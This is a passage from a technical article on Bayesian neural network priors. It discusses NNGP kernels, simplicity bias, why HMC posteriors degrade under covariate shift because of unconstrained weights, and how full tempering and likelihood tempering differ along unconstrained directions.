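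Biases change the prior near the origin because they let the function bend at other points. With σ_b² = 1 and σ_w² = 2, the prior variance in one dimension is 2 + 2x². It rises about 50-fold between x = 1 and x = 10, and 99-fold between x = 10 and x = 100, so the growth is again quadratic far from the origin.

### Uncertainty away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether a Bayesian neural network is uncertain about inputs unlike those in training, as many people expect. They used a small problem whose training inputs came from two Gaussian clusters, and treated the labels as numbers so that the Gaussian process formulas would be exact. They then mapped the posterior standard deviation of the function over the input space.

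With the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low around the two clusters and high everywhere else. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, it did not follow the clusters in this way. D'Angelo and Henning explain the difference by writing the posterior variance as

$$\text{variance}(x^*) = k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x^*)\, k(x^*, x_i)$$

where the coefficients β_i depend on the training inputs and on x\*. For the squared-exponential kernel, the first term is constant and the sum resembles an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x\*. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the data. Neither half of this account works for the ReLU kernel. Its first term varies with x\*, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that its covariances track the distance between inputs.

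Other activation functions gave other maps. For a single hidden layer of cosine units, the kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2} \left( e^{-\sigma_w^2 \|x - x'\|^2 / 2d} + e^{-\sigma_w^2 \|x + x'\|^2 / 2d \,-\, 2\sigma_b^2} \right)$$

The first exponential is a squared-exponential kernel, and the second quickly approaches zero as the input vectors get longer, so the uncertainty looked like that of the squared-exponential process. Networks of radial basis units, which are active only near a centre, behaved similarly close to the origin. Farther out, their uncertainty shrank, because few of the randomly placed centres lie there and the prior variance tends to a small value. A modeller can use these results to choose an activation function based on the function prior it produces.

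These formulas hold for infinite width, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the experiment with finite networks and HMC. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the corresponding Gaussian processes, so the ReLU result is unlikely to come from the infinite-width limit or a poor approximation to the posterior. The problem was small, though, and they warn that the link between variance and data density probably breaks down badly in high dimensions, even for the squared-exponential kernel.

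They also tested images by splitting the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each, with 1,000 training images per task, and computing the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher standard deviation than the least uncertain clothing photograph. This compares two extreme cases, so it shows only that the two ranges overlap, but the overlap means that no threshold on the standard deviation can accept all the digits and reject all the clothing. The growth of variance with the length of the input vector may be one reason for such failures. Without biases, the network outputs zero for an entirely black image whatever its weights, so the output has no uncertainty even if the training data contained nothing like that image.

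High uncertainty away from the data is not always desirable. D'Angelo and Henning generated data with a periodic pattern and compared the squared-exponential kernel with one that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower average error on test data, 0.014 against 0.029, although the ranges around these averages overlapped. Its uncertainty also stayed low far from the training inputs, where it repeated the pattern. This low uncertainty is justified only if the pattern continues outside the training range, in which case the squared-exponential kernel's return to zero is a failure to generalise. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and good detection of unfamiliar inputs may conflict.

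### What finite width changes

The kernel of an infinitely wide network does not depend on the labels. In a finite network, the kernel is an average over H random hidden units, so it varies from draw to draw. For a bias-free ReLU layer, the average that determines an input's variance has a relative standard deviation of about 22% with 100 units and 2% with 10,000. The prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, and the labels can make some of those kernels more probable than others.

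Observing the labels still does not change p(f\*|f_X), but this distribution may not have the simple form it has for a single Gaussian process, where the predictive variance never depends on the labels. Suppose the kernel gives function values a variance of either 1 at every input or 9 at every input, with equal probability, and that f\* is independent of f_X given the kernel. The prior variance of f\* is then 5. If the training value is 0.5, the smaller variance becomes more probable and the variance of f\* falls to 3.2. If the training value is 6, the larger variance becomes almost certain and the variance of f\* rises to 9.

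*Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) derives the kernel on which the posterior concentrates in a wide network. Every departure from the infinite-width kernel carries a penalty, which is larger the more rarely random weights produce that departure. The posterior concentrates on the kernel that minimises the sum of this penalty and a term for how poorly the kernel fits the labels. This kernel differs from the infinite-width one unless the labels are all zero. The derivation raises the likelihood to a power equal to the width, so the data count for more as the network grows. The result therefore doesn't describe the ordinary posterior in the infinite-width limit, where the kernel stays fixed. But it does show why a finite network may extrapolate differently from its Gaussian process, since the labels can influence which input features most affect the kernel.

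### Random draws from a ResNet-20

The most direct way to learn about the prior of a network that processes photographs is to sample from it. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) did so in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with connections that skip layers. They drew all the weights from N(0, I), ran the CIFAR-10 training images through the network, and averaged the predicted class probabilities over the images.

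A typical draw from the prior put most of the probability on the same few of the ten classes for nearly all the images. The favored classes varied between draws, and the class probabilities averaged over 100 draws were close to uniform. Another experiment, with priors that scale the variance to the size of each layer, gave similar results. Wenzel and colleagues call N(0, I) a poor prior for this network and suspect that it is part of the reason cold posteriors predict better.

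The uniform average describes the prior for one image at a time, so it doesn't show how strongly the prior correlates the labels of different images, which affects predictions. In an extreme case, each draw would pick one class at random and assign it to every image. Every image would then have a 10% chance of being a frog, but after a single label of "frog", the model would assign 100% probability to "frog" for all other images.

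The recursion for ReLU networks suggests an explanation. Depth raises the correlation between the outputs at different inputs, so the class with the largest output for one image tends to have the largest output for others. If the outputs are also large in magnitude, the network gives that class nearly all the probability. This explanation is only partial because the recursion leaves out a ResNet's skip connections and normalisation steps.

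It is less clear how much the finding matters once there are data. CIFAR-10 has thousands of labelled images of each class, and they rule out every function that puts nearly all images into a few classes. The draws describe p(f_X), the part of the prior that the labels correct. An unconstrained prediction depends on p(f\*|f_X), and a prior whose typical draws look absurd might still have a sensible conditional distribution among the rare draws that fit. The experiment does not test this. Still, Wenzel and colleagues give a good reason for suspicion by noting that statisticians have met other priors that seemed harmless but turned out to be highly informative.

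### A preference for simple functions

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies Boolean functions of seven variables, a small enough problem to examine closely which functions a prior favours. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. Under a uniform prior over these functions, 10⁸ random draws would almost certainly all be different.

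Mingard and colleagues instead drew the weights of a ten-layer network 10⁸ times from a Gaussian and recorded which function each draw computed. They measured a function's complexity K by Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives a low value to a string that consists largely of repeated patterns. Some functions came up again and again, and these were simple. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, in line with an earlier bound of the form

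$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

where a and b are constants. The bound only limits the probability from above, so a complex function cannot be common but a simple one can be rare.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which counteracts this preference. If each function had probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects would cancel, and a random network would be about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). A network would then be about 2,000 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 10.

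Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 in networks with the tanh activation, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The probability went from nearly even across levels of complexity to heavily concentrated on complex functions, although the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability per function. Large weights push tanh units close to −1 or 1, where they act almost like switches, and a small change in the input can flip many of them.

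With ReLU units, the standard deviation hardly mattered. In networks without biases, this is because multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes the size of the output but not its sign, and the sign determines whether the function returns 0 or 1. If such a network has ten layers of weights, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 1,024. A wider prior on the weights therefore doesn't change the network's decisions, but it makes the predicted probabilities far more extreme.

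Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance, as the earlier count of Boolean functions implies. Networks with weights of standard deviation 1 predicted simple target functions much better than networks with standard deviation 8. The gap narrowed for more complex targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. In the Bayesian calculation, these differences in test error come from the prior.

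These networks were trained, not sampled from a posterior, and the difference could matter. Mingard and colleagues checked whether it did by multiplying their estimated prior over complexity by the average likelihood at each level. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found, for several targets and training set sizes. They found a similar pattern for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where wider weight distributions and more tanh layers led to larger test errors. The evidence from images is weaker because they could measure complexity only indirectly and could not calculate the likelihood.

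### Where the preference comes from, and where it hurts

*Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that the preference for simple functions depends on common network components, namely ReLU activations, skip connections and layer normalisation (which rescales the values within a layer). It studies the functions computed by untrained networks with random weights, and measures a function's complexity by the frequencies in it, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well its outputs compress. ReLU networks had the preference at every depth and weight size. With other activations, it varied with the size of the weights, and a network that represents its function through Fourier frequencies did not have it at all.

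Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, started from the same link between ReLU and simplicity bias and asked when a different activation would be better. They represented the activation as a flexible curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve the network's predictions on validation data. They compared the resulting networks with ReLU networks on more than 20 datasets.

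The search brought almost no improvement in image classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant close to one practitioners already use. Elsewhere it found activations that beat ReLU by producing more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, the new activations closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. Networks also improved when they had to output a digit's value as a number instead of sorting the same images into ten classes. In modular addition, where sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, training converged about ten times faster. A single activation learned across 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

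Teney and colleagues also made random changes to the weights of trained networks. For one tabular dataset, weight settings near the best solution produced much more complex functions than those near the ReLU network's solution. This fits the idea that a prior favours the functions that fill the most weight space. But the study used simple fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way, so it does not measure how much a Bayesian average would gain from replacing ReLU.

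### Does the preference need a justification?

Wilson and Izmailov defend vague Gaussian priors on weights by arguing that the architecture mostly determines which functions are probable, and that a good architecture gives high probability to functions that suit the problem. On this view, the modeller puts knowledge into the design of the network and need not have an opinion about any single weight. Wenzel and colleagues find the idea plausible but are cautious about it, for the same reasons that led them to sample from the prior.

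The Boolean experiments partly support the defence. A vague distribution over weights produced a strongly non-uniform distribution over functions, which led to good predictions of simple targets. But with tanh units, this useful preference for simple functions weakened when the weight variance was too large, so the architecture and the variance have to suit each other.

A deeper objection is that a preference for simple functions has no justification independent of the task. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three points, and it gives f(0) = 9. In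 all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and as with the Boolean functions earlier, equal numbers of them give each possible value at 0.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the straight line and the cubic belong to equally small families of functions. The line has the form a₁x + a₀, the cubic has the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and each family has 361 members. So even if a small family is less likely to fit by luck, that gives no reason to prefer the line. The cubic's family looks contrived to people, but nothing in the three data points makes it so.

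The success of simple functions on earlier problems is evidence that they will work on the next one only if we already assume that new problems resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating the sequence of problems as one large learning problem and applying the same counting argument. However many problems we have seen, the same number of possible continuations assign each function to the next problem.

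What counts as "simple" also depends on how functions are described. Any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives short descriptions to the functions the prior makes probable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the complexity of a given sequence can differ by any amount between two description languages, depending on the languages chosen. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity. This is reassuring about the measures researchers normally use, but it cannot show that functions in nature are simple by those measures. Mingard and colleagues accept the general point and note that all their learners would do equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions.

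Ebtekar and colleagues propose a universal prior over computer programs, which favours functions that are easy to describe given everything the learner already knows. Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantees of such theories depend on a preference for simplicity. He attributes them to giving some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and one can describe that weighting without mentioning simplicity.

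Most of this is compatible with Wilson and Izmailov's defence, which requires only that the prior suit the task at hand. Whether it does is an empirical question, and there is good evidence that it does for ordinary image classification. Teney and colleagues searched a wide range of activations for a better one than ReLU and found hardly any improvement. But this evidence comes from ordinary test images, which do not test the predictions that training data leave unconstrained.

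In another experiment, they joined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one picture. In the training set, either half was enough to determine the label, so the data left open which half the networks would use. They then tested the networks on pictures in which only one half matched the label and the other was random. The ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph matched the label, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance.

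Teney and colleagues made the networks rely more on the photograph by changing only the activation function, although the digit dominated again after long enough training. They found this function using validation pictures in which the photograph predicted the label and the digit did not. A second validation set, with the roles reversed, produced an activation function that favoured the digit. The training labels were the same in both cases, and the researchers decided which half of the picture should count by choosing the validation set.

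## Unconstrained weights when the inputs shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and use that leaves the correct answer for each input unchanged. For example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs may later receive noisy ones. Researchers often recommend Bayesian averaging here because it combines many functions that fit the training data. But HMC, the most faithful approximation to the exact average, gave disappointing results.

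Using the ResNet-20 from their large HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that the HMC average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the HMC average scored 44% and the MAP solution scored 69%. In a follow-up study, they traced much of the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain.

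The follow-up used two small networks to limit the computation needed for HMC. One was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST. The other was a convolutional network, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each, the follow-up ran a single HMC chain, discarded the first 10 samples and averaged the predictions of the remaining 90. The table gives the fully connected network's percentage accuracy on clean and corrupted test digits. Mean-field inference is variational inference with independent Gaussians.

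| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Scaling | Brightness | Stripe | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 22.3 | 34.8 | 63.3 |
| Mean-field | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 70.0 |
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 77.6 | 50.6 | 34.1 | 68.0 |

The three methods are almost equally accurate on clean digits, but HMC is 27 points less accurate than MAP under Gaussian noise and 28 points less accurate under a change of brightness. Too few samples can't explain the gap, since running the chain for 1,200 samples instead of 100 barely changed HMC's accuracy on most corruptions. The gap also varies a lot between corruptions. HMC and MAP do equally badly with stripes across the digits, so an explanation has to account for which corruptions hurt HMC more than MAP.

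### A pixel that is always black

A weight on a "dead pixel", such as MNIST's always-black corners, keeps its prior distribution, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let v be the weight from a dead pixel to one hidden unit, and let r be all the other weights in the network. Because v only ever multiplies zero in training, it has no effect on any training output, and p(D|v, r) = p(D|r). If the prior treats v as independent of the other weights, Bayes' theorem gives

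$$p(v, r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)}\; p(v) = p(r \mid D)\; p(v)$$

If the pixel is black in every training image, the posterior for v is the same as its prior, and v remains independent of everything the network has learned, no matter how many images there are. This is Lemma 1 of Izmailov and colleagues.

Noise at test time makes these pixels non-zero. Suppose 100 pixels are dead, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the weights have a prior variance of 0.01, as in the experiments. In a network drawn from the posterior, the dead pixels then add a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 9 × 0.01) = 3 to each hidden unit's sum. This is slightly more than the standard deviation of 2.8 that a clean image with 784 pixels of typical size 1 would produce under the same prior.

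### Inputs on a plane

Dead pixels are easy to find and remove, but they are a special case of a more general problem. Suppose every training input satisfies the same linear equation,

$$c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_m x_m = c_0$$

where the squares of all the constants, including c₀, add up to 1. Let w₁, …, w_m be the weights into one hidden unit and b its bias. Proposition 2 of Izmailov and colleagues concerns the combination

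$$w_c = c_1 w_1 + \dots + c_m w_m - c_0 b$$

If the first-layer weights and biases have independent priors N(0, α²), the posterior for w_c is also N(0, α²), and the MAP solution sets w_c to zero.

The proof reduces the equation to the dead-pixel case by changing coordinates. If we treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, every training input is perpendicular to the vector (c₁, …, c_m, −c₀). If we then rotate the axes so that this vector lies along the first axis, the first coordinate of every training input is zero. The rotation doesn't change the prior, because independent Gaussians with equal variances have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so Lemma 1 applies to the weight on the new first coordinate.

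For example, if preprocessing rescales the images so that black has the value −0.4, a corner weight affects the training outputs. But raising it by 1 and raising the bias by 0.4 leaves every training output unchanged, so one combination of the two is still unconstrained. Similarly, in the earlier model with two equal features, the inputs satisfy x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the unconstrained combination is w₁ − w₂. The proposition needs equal prior variances. With variances of 4 and 1, the labels shifted the posterior mean of w₁ − w₂ to 0.6, and its MAP value was also nonzero.

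Real images rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, but many come close. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST images and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The images hardly vary in the remaining directions, so those directions behave much like constant ones. In a linear model with unit noise, 60,000 examples with a variance of 0.0001 along some direction would reduce the variance of the corresponding weight only from 0.01 to 0.0094.

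Izmailov and colleagues checked the proposition by measuring the first-layer weights along the principal components of the training images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance components, the weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the prior's spread, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 lowest-variance components badly damaged the HMC predictions but not the MAP ones, while noise along the 50 highest-variance components affected both about equally.

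### Filters and patches

A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image. A weight that multiplies a corner pixel in one patch multiplies a pixel in the middle of the digit in another, so a black corner does not by itself leave any weight unconstrained. But each filter works like a hidden unit whose inputs are the patches, so the same argument applies if all the patches in all the training images satisfy one linear equation. This is Proposition 3. In the experiments, the filters' weights along low-variance patch directions again kept the prior's spread under HMC.

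The proposition helps predict which corruptions do harm. Moving a digit sideways produces patches like those seen in training, and the convolutional network handled shifted digits well under HMC. Gaussian noise changes the patches in every direction, including those in which the training patches hardly varied, and HMC did badly on noisy digits.

Changes in brightness do damage in a different way. Adding a constant to every pixel changes each of a filter's outputs by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. If the sum is negative enough, every output falls below zero and the ReLU activation sets them all to zero. With a prior that pulled these sums towards zero, the convolutional network matched or outperformed MAP on all but two of the MNIST corruptions. The EmpCov prior, which reduces the variance of the weights along directions in which the training inputs vary little, helped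 with noise but did little for brightness, so the two kinds of damage have partly separate causes.

Linear equations among the inputs matter in these networks because their first layers compute weighted sums. In other architectures, other kinds of equations can leave weights unconstrained. For example, suppose a network multiplies powers of its inputs, f(x) = x₁^(w₁) x₂^(w₂), and x₁x₂ = 1 in every training example. The network's outputs on the training data then depend only on w₁ − w₂, and w₁ + w₂ keeps its prior. At the new input (10, 10), the output is 10 to the power w₁ + w₂. With independent N(0, 1) priors, the Bayesian mean there is about 200, whereas the MAP solution sets w₁ + w₂ to zero and predicts 1.

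### Very small training sets

The same problem can arise without any shift when there are few training examples. Fifty MNIST images constrain at most 50 of the 785 directions in which a hidden unit's weights and bias can vary, so at least 735 remain unconstrained. New digits from the same source differ from the first fifty in many of the unconstrained directions.

Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on small samples of MNIST. With 50 examples, HMC scored 53.4% and MAP 66.4%. With 100, HMC scored 65.4% and MAP 74.3%, and with 1,000 both scored about 90%. A thousand images still don't constrain every direction, because many pixels are dead. They suggest that at this sample size, the directions with little variation are much the same in the sample as in the whole dataset, so ordinary test digits don't vary much along them either.

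Unconstrained weights may be normal in larger networks. In their ResNet-20, Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had nearly the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior. Kobialka and colleagues, using far longer sampling runs than earlier work, also found that surplus weights lead to posteriors aligned with the prior. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because weights that look unconstrained individually can still be tightly constrained in combination. If 1,000 weights are independent with variance 1 under the prior, and the data fix their sum exactly, each weight's variance falls only to 0.999.

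### Why averaging does not cancel the damage

The random weights on dead pixels have mean zero, so in a linear model their effects cancel in the average. If a test input is shifted off the training plane by a perpendicular vector v, the prediction changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance α²‖v‖². This increases the uncertainty but doesn't change the posterior mean, which equals the MAP prediction in Bayesian linear regression.

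A linear classifier with two classes behaves similarly. Suppose a clean image gets a score of 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 88%. If unconstrained weights add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to the score, the average probability drops to about 58%, so the classifier still predicts the same class but with much less confidence.

A ReLU unit breaks this cancellation. Suppose the constrained weights give it a sum of 1, and a dead pixel of brightness t adds tv, with v drawn from N(0, 1). The unit's average output is

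$$E[\max(0,\, 1 + t v)]$$

which equals 1 at t = 0, 1.76 at t = 3 and 4.51 at t = 10. Negative sums become zero while positive ones pass through, so a wider spread raises the average. The next layer receives values unlike any in training, and the class with the largest average probability can change. With v = 0, as in the MAP solution, the output is 1 whatever the brightness.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that when a pixel is bright enough, the class each sampled network predicts depends only on the network's weights and not on the rest of the image, except when classes are nearly tied. Averaging many such networks gives nearly the same class probabilities for every such image. Their proof assumes that all the other weights have a fixed maximum size, which Gaussian priors do not guarantee.

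The earlier HMC study offered a simpler explanation, that HMC samples fit the training data less closely than ordinarily trained networks do. Averaging many samples made up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST digits with strong noise, a single HMC sample scored about 20% and an ordinarily trained network nearly 60%. The two explanations are compatible, because random weights on dead pixels would also make a single sample sensitive to noise. But only the later one implies that the harm comes from noise along low-variance directions.

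### The MAP solution relies on the prior too

The MAP solution is insensitive to unconstrained directions only because it sets the weights along them to the peak of the prior, which is at zero for the standard Gaussian. If the prior for each corner weight were centred on 1 instead, MAP would set all of these weights to 1, and noise would disturb its predictions too.

MAP in effect treats variation never seen in training as irrelevant. This works well for random noise in the corners of a digit image, but less well when the unseen variation separates two possible explanations of the labels. In the two-feature model with equal variances, for example, MAP gives equal weight to the animal and the background. Robustness to noise is therefore poor evidence that a method has identified the right feature.

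### Why rougher approximations can look more robust

Like MAP, deep ensembles are insensitive to unconstrained directions, because their members are roughly MAP solutions. On MNIST images corrupted with fog, a deep ensemble of convolutional networks kept over 90% accuracy, while the accuracy of HMC with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, fell to chance.

Mean-field variational inference is more robust than HMC for another reason. It treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which w₁ + w₂ is well known and w₁ − w₂ is not. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear regression. For example, suppose both weights in the two-feature model have N(0, 1) priors and we observe ten labels at (1, 1), each with noise of variance 1.

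| New input | Exact posterior variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.18 |

Mean-field inference is too uncertain about inputs like those in training and far too certain about others. As labels accumulate, its variance at (1, −1) shrinks towards zero, although none of the labels gives any information about that prediction. In a ReLU network, the smaller spread would also mean that shifted inputs cause less disturbance. Odgers and colleagues prove that, with equal prior variances, mean-field inference has an average variance on the training inputs at least as large as that of the exact posterior. Their proofs cover only linear regression.

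An exception to this account is a single pixel that is always zero. Its weight is independent of the others under the exact posterior, so mean-field inference can reproduce that weight's prior perfectly and should be just as vulnerable. MNIST contains both such pixels and near-constant combinations of pixels, which may be why mean-field inference scored between HMC and MAP on noisy digits.

Results from approximate methods are therefore weak evidence of how the exact posterior behaves under shift. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared large ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of approximate Bayesian ones. The Bayesian ensembles did better on out-of-distribution measures and worse on familiar data, the reverse of HMC's results on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues warn that a Bayesian method's success on corrupted images may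 be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

### Starting values as a hidden prior

Many networks are trained without weight decay, in which case nothing pulls an unconstrained weight towards zero. The gradient of the training loss along an unconstrained direction is zero, so the weights never move in that direction, and a corner weight that starts at 0.3 is still 0.3 after training.

Izmailov and colleagues drew starting weights uniformly between −b and b, with b from 0.001 to 1, and trained without weight decay. Smaller starting weights improved accuracy on most types of input corruption. Removing weight decay did little harm with standard starting weights, because these are already small.

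Melamed and colleagues studied the consequences for adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to change a network's answer. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs from a linear subspace. The first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values. If the subspace leaves out ℓ of the d input dimensions and k of the m hidden units are active at an input, then with high probability the slope of the output perpendicular to the subspace is at least

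$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions unused, this comes to 0.47 for standard starting values. Under further conditions, a small step off the subspace is enough to flip the predicted class. These conditions are restrictive because they require far more unused dimensions than hidden units. Smaller starting weights or a large enough weight penalty made the networks more robust.

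Random starting weights can even reproduce the Bayesian posterior. In the two-feature model, the features are equal in every training example, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts at (0.3, −0.1) and has to reach w₁ + w₂ = 1, it ends at (0.7, 0.3), and the difference between the weights stays at 0.4. Training many networks from starting points drawn from N(0, 1) priors would give weights whose sums all equal 1 and whose differences still follow N(0, 2), which is exactly the posterior under unlimited data. An ensemble of these networks would be as uncertain as the Bayesian average, so an ensemble's robustness depends on weight decay or small starting weights.

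In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a method. They train a Gaussian distribution over the weights, starting it at the prior, and do not penalize it for moving away. For linear regression with more weights than examples, they prove that training ends at the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the data perfectly. They measure closeness by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They expect the starting point to have a more complicated effect in deep networks.

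### Failure or proper doubt?

One response to these results is that HMC's great uncertainty about images with bright corners is justified, because the training images contain no information about bright corners. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) make a similar argument about an input that hardly varies in training. They argue that predictions should be less certain when that input takes a new value, because the training data cannot separate its coefficient from the intercept. Unlike the usual posterior, their method uses a prior that depends on the new input.

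The HMC average does seem to be less confident on unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues found that it gave a random CIFAR-10 photograph higher confidence than a random photograph of a house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for a deep ensemble.

Izmailov and colleagues reply that the corrupted images are still clearly recognisable, and that representing uncertainty well should not mean having "little idea" about them. They also find it surprising that HMC improves accuracy on familiar images but greatly reduces it on shifted ones, since the two usually rise and fall together. They cite deep ensembles as evidence that a method can both detect unfamiliar images and classify corrupted ones better than MAP.

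If the network's uncertainty were appropriate, its predicted probabilities should remain reliable even when its accuracy drops. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC gave the small network better probabilities than MAP did on average. At high levels of corruption, HMC's probabilities were much worse than a deep ensemble's, and on the most heavily pixelated images they were also worse than MAP's. Appropriate uncertainty can therefore explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

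Much of the disagreement is about the prior. Under an independent Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a pixel in the middle of the digit, so HMC's uncertainty about a digit with bright corners is justified under that prior. People know that specks in the corner do not turn a 3 into an 8, but the prior does not include that knowledge. The MAP solution behaves as if that knowledge were included. If a bright corner carried real information, such as a mark that a hospital starts adding to urgent scans, the MAP solution would ignore it, and its confidence would not change.

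## Cold posteriors and unconstrained predictions

Along an unconstrained direction, HMC averages over the whole spread of the prior, while the MAP solution uses only its peak. There is a range of options between these two, which a temperature T controls. Wenzel and colleagues define the tempered posterior as

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \left(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\right)^{1/T}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T below 1 it is a cold posterior, which puts more probability on the weight settings with the highest posterior density. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the MAP solutions. Wenzel and colleagues found that a cold posterior predicted held-out data better than the ordinary one, and called this the cold posterior effect. This is awkward for Bayesians because, if the prior and the likelihood are both right, no other temperature can predict better on average than T =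 1.

Many researchers temper only the likelihood:

$$p_T^{\text{lik}}(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)$$

At T = 0.1, both kinds of tempering count every training example ten times, but full tempering also raises the prior to the tenth power. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) note in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* that with Gaussian noise of variance σ², likelihood tempering amounts to assuming a noise variance of Tσ². The two kinds of tempering often give nearly the same predictions on inputs like those in training, but their predictions can differ enormously where the training data do not constrain them.

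### Temperature along an unconstrained direction

Let v again be a weight on a pixel that is black in every training image, and let r be all the other weights. The posterior is p(r|D) p(v), and full tempering raises both factors to the power 1/T. If v has a Gaussian prior with variance α², its variance under the tempered posterior is Tα². Likelihood tempering changes only the distribution of r, so v keeps its prior variance at every temperature.

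In the earlier example, noise on 100 dead pixels added a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to each hidden unit's sum. Full tempering at T = 0.01 cuts that standard deviation to 0.3, which is small compared with the 2.8 that a clean image typically produces. Likelihood tempering leaves it at 3.

The two-feature model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates both kinds of input. Suppose both weights have N(0, 1) priors, and the training data are ten labels at (1, 1) that average 1, with noise variance 1. Each cell gives the mean and variance of f(x).

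| Posterior | (1, 1), as in training | (1, −1), unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T = 1 | 0.952, 0.095 | 0, 2 |
| Full tempering, T = 0.1 | 0.952, 0.010 | 0, 0.2 |
| Likelihood tempering, T = 0.1 | 0.995, 0.010 | 0, 2 |
| MAP solution | 0.952, 0 | 0, 0 |

On the familiar input, both kinds of tempering cut the variance to about 0.010, and their means differ by 0.04. On the other input, their variances differ by a factor of ten. In a linear model with Gaussian priors and noise, full tempering never moves the mean, so it doesn't change the relative weight the model gives to the animal and the background. It only makes the model more confident in that weighting, although the labels contain no information about it.

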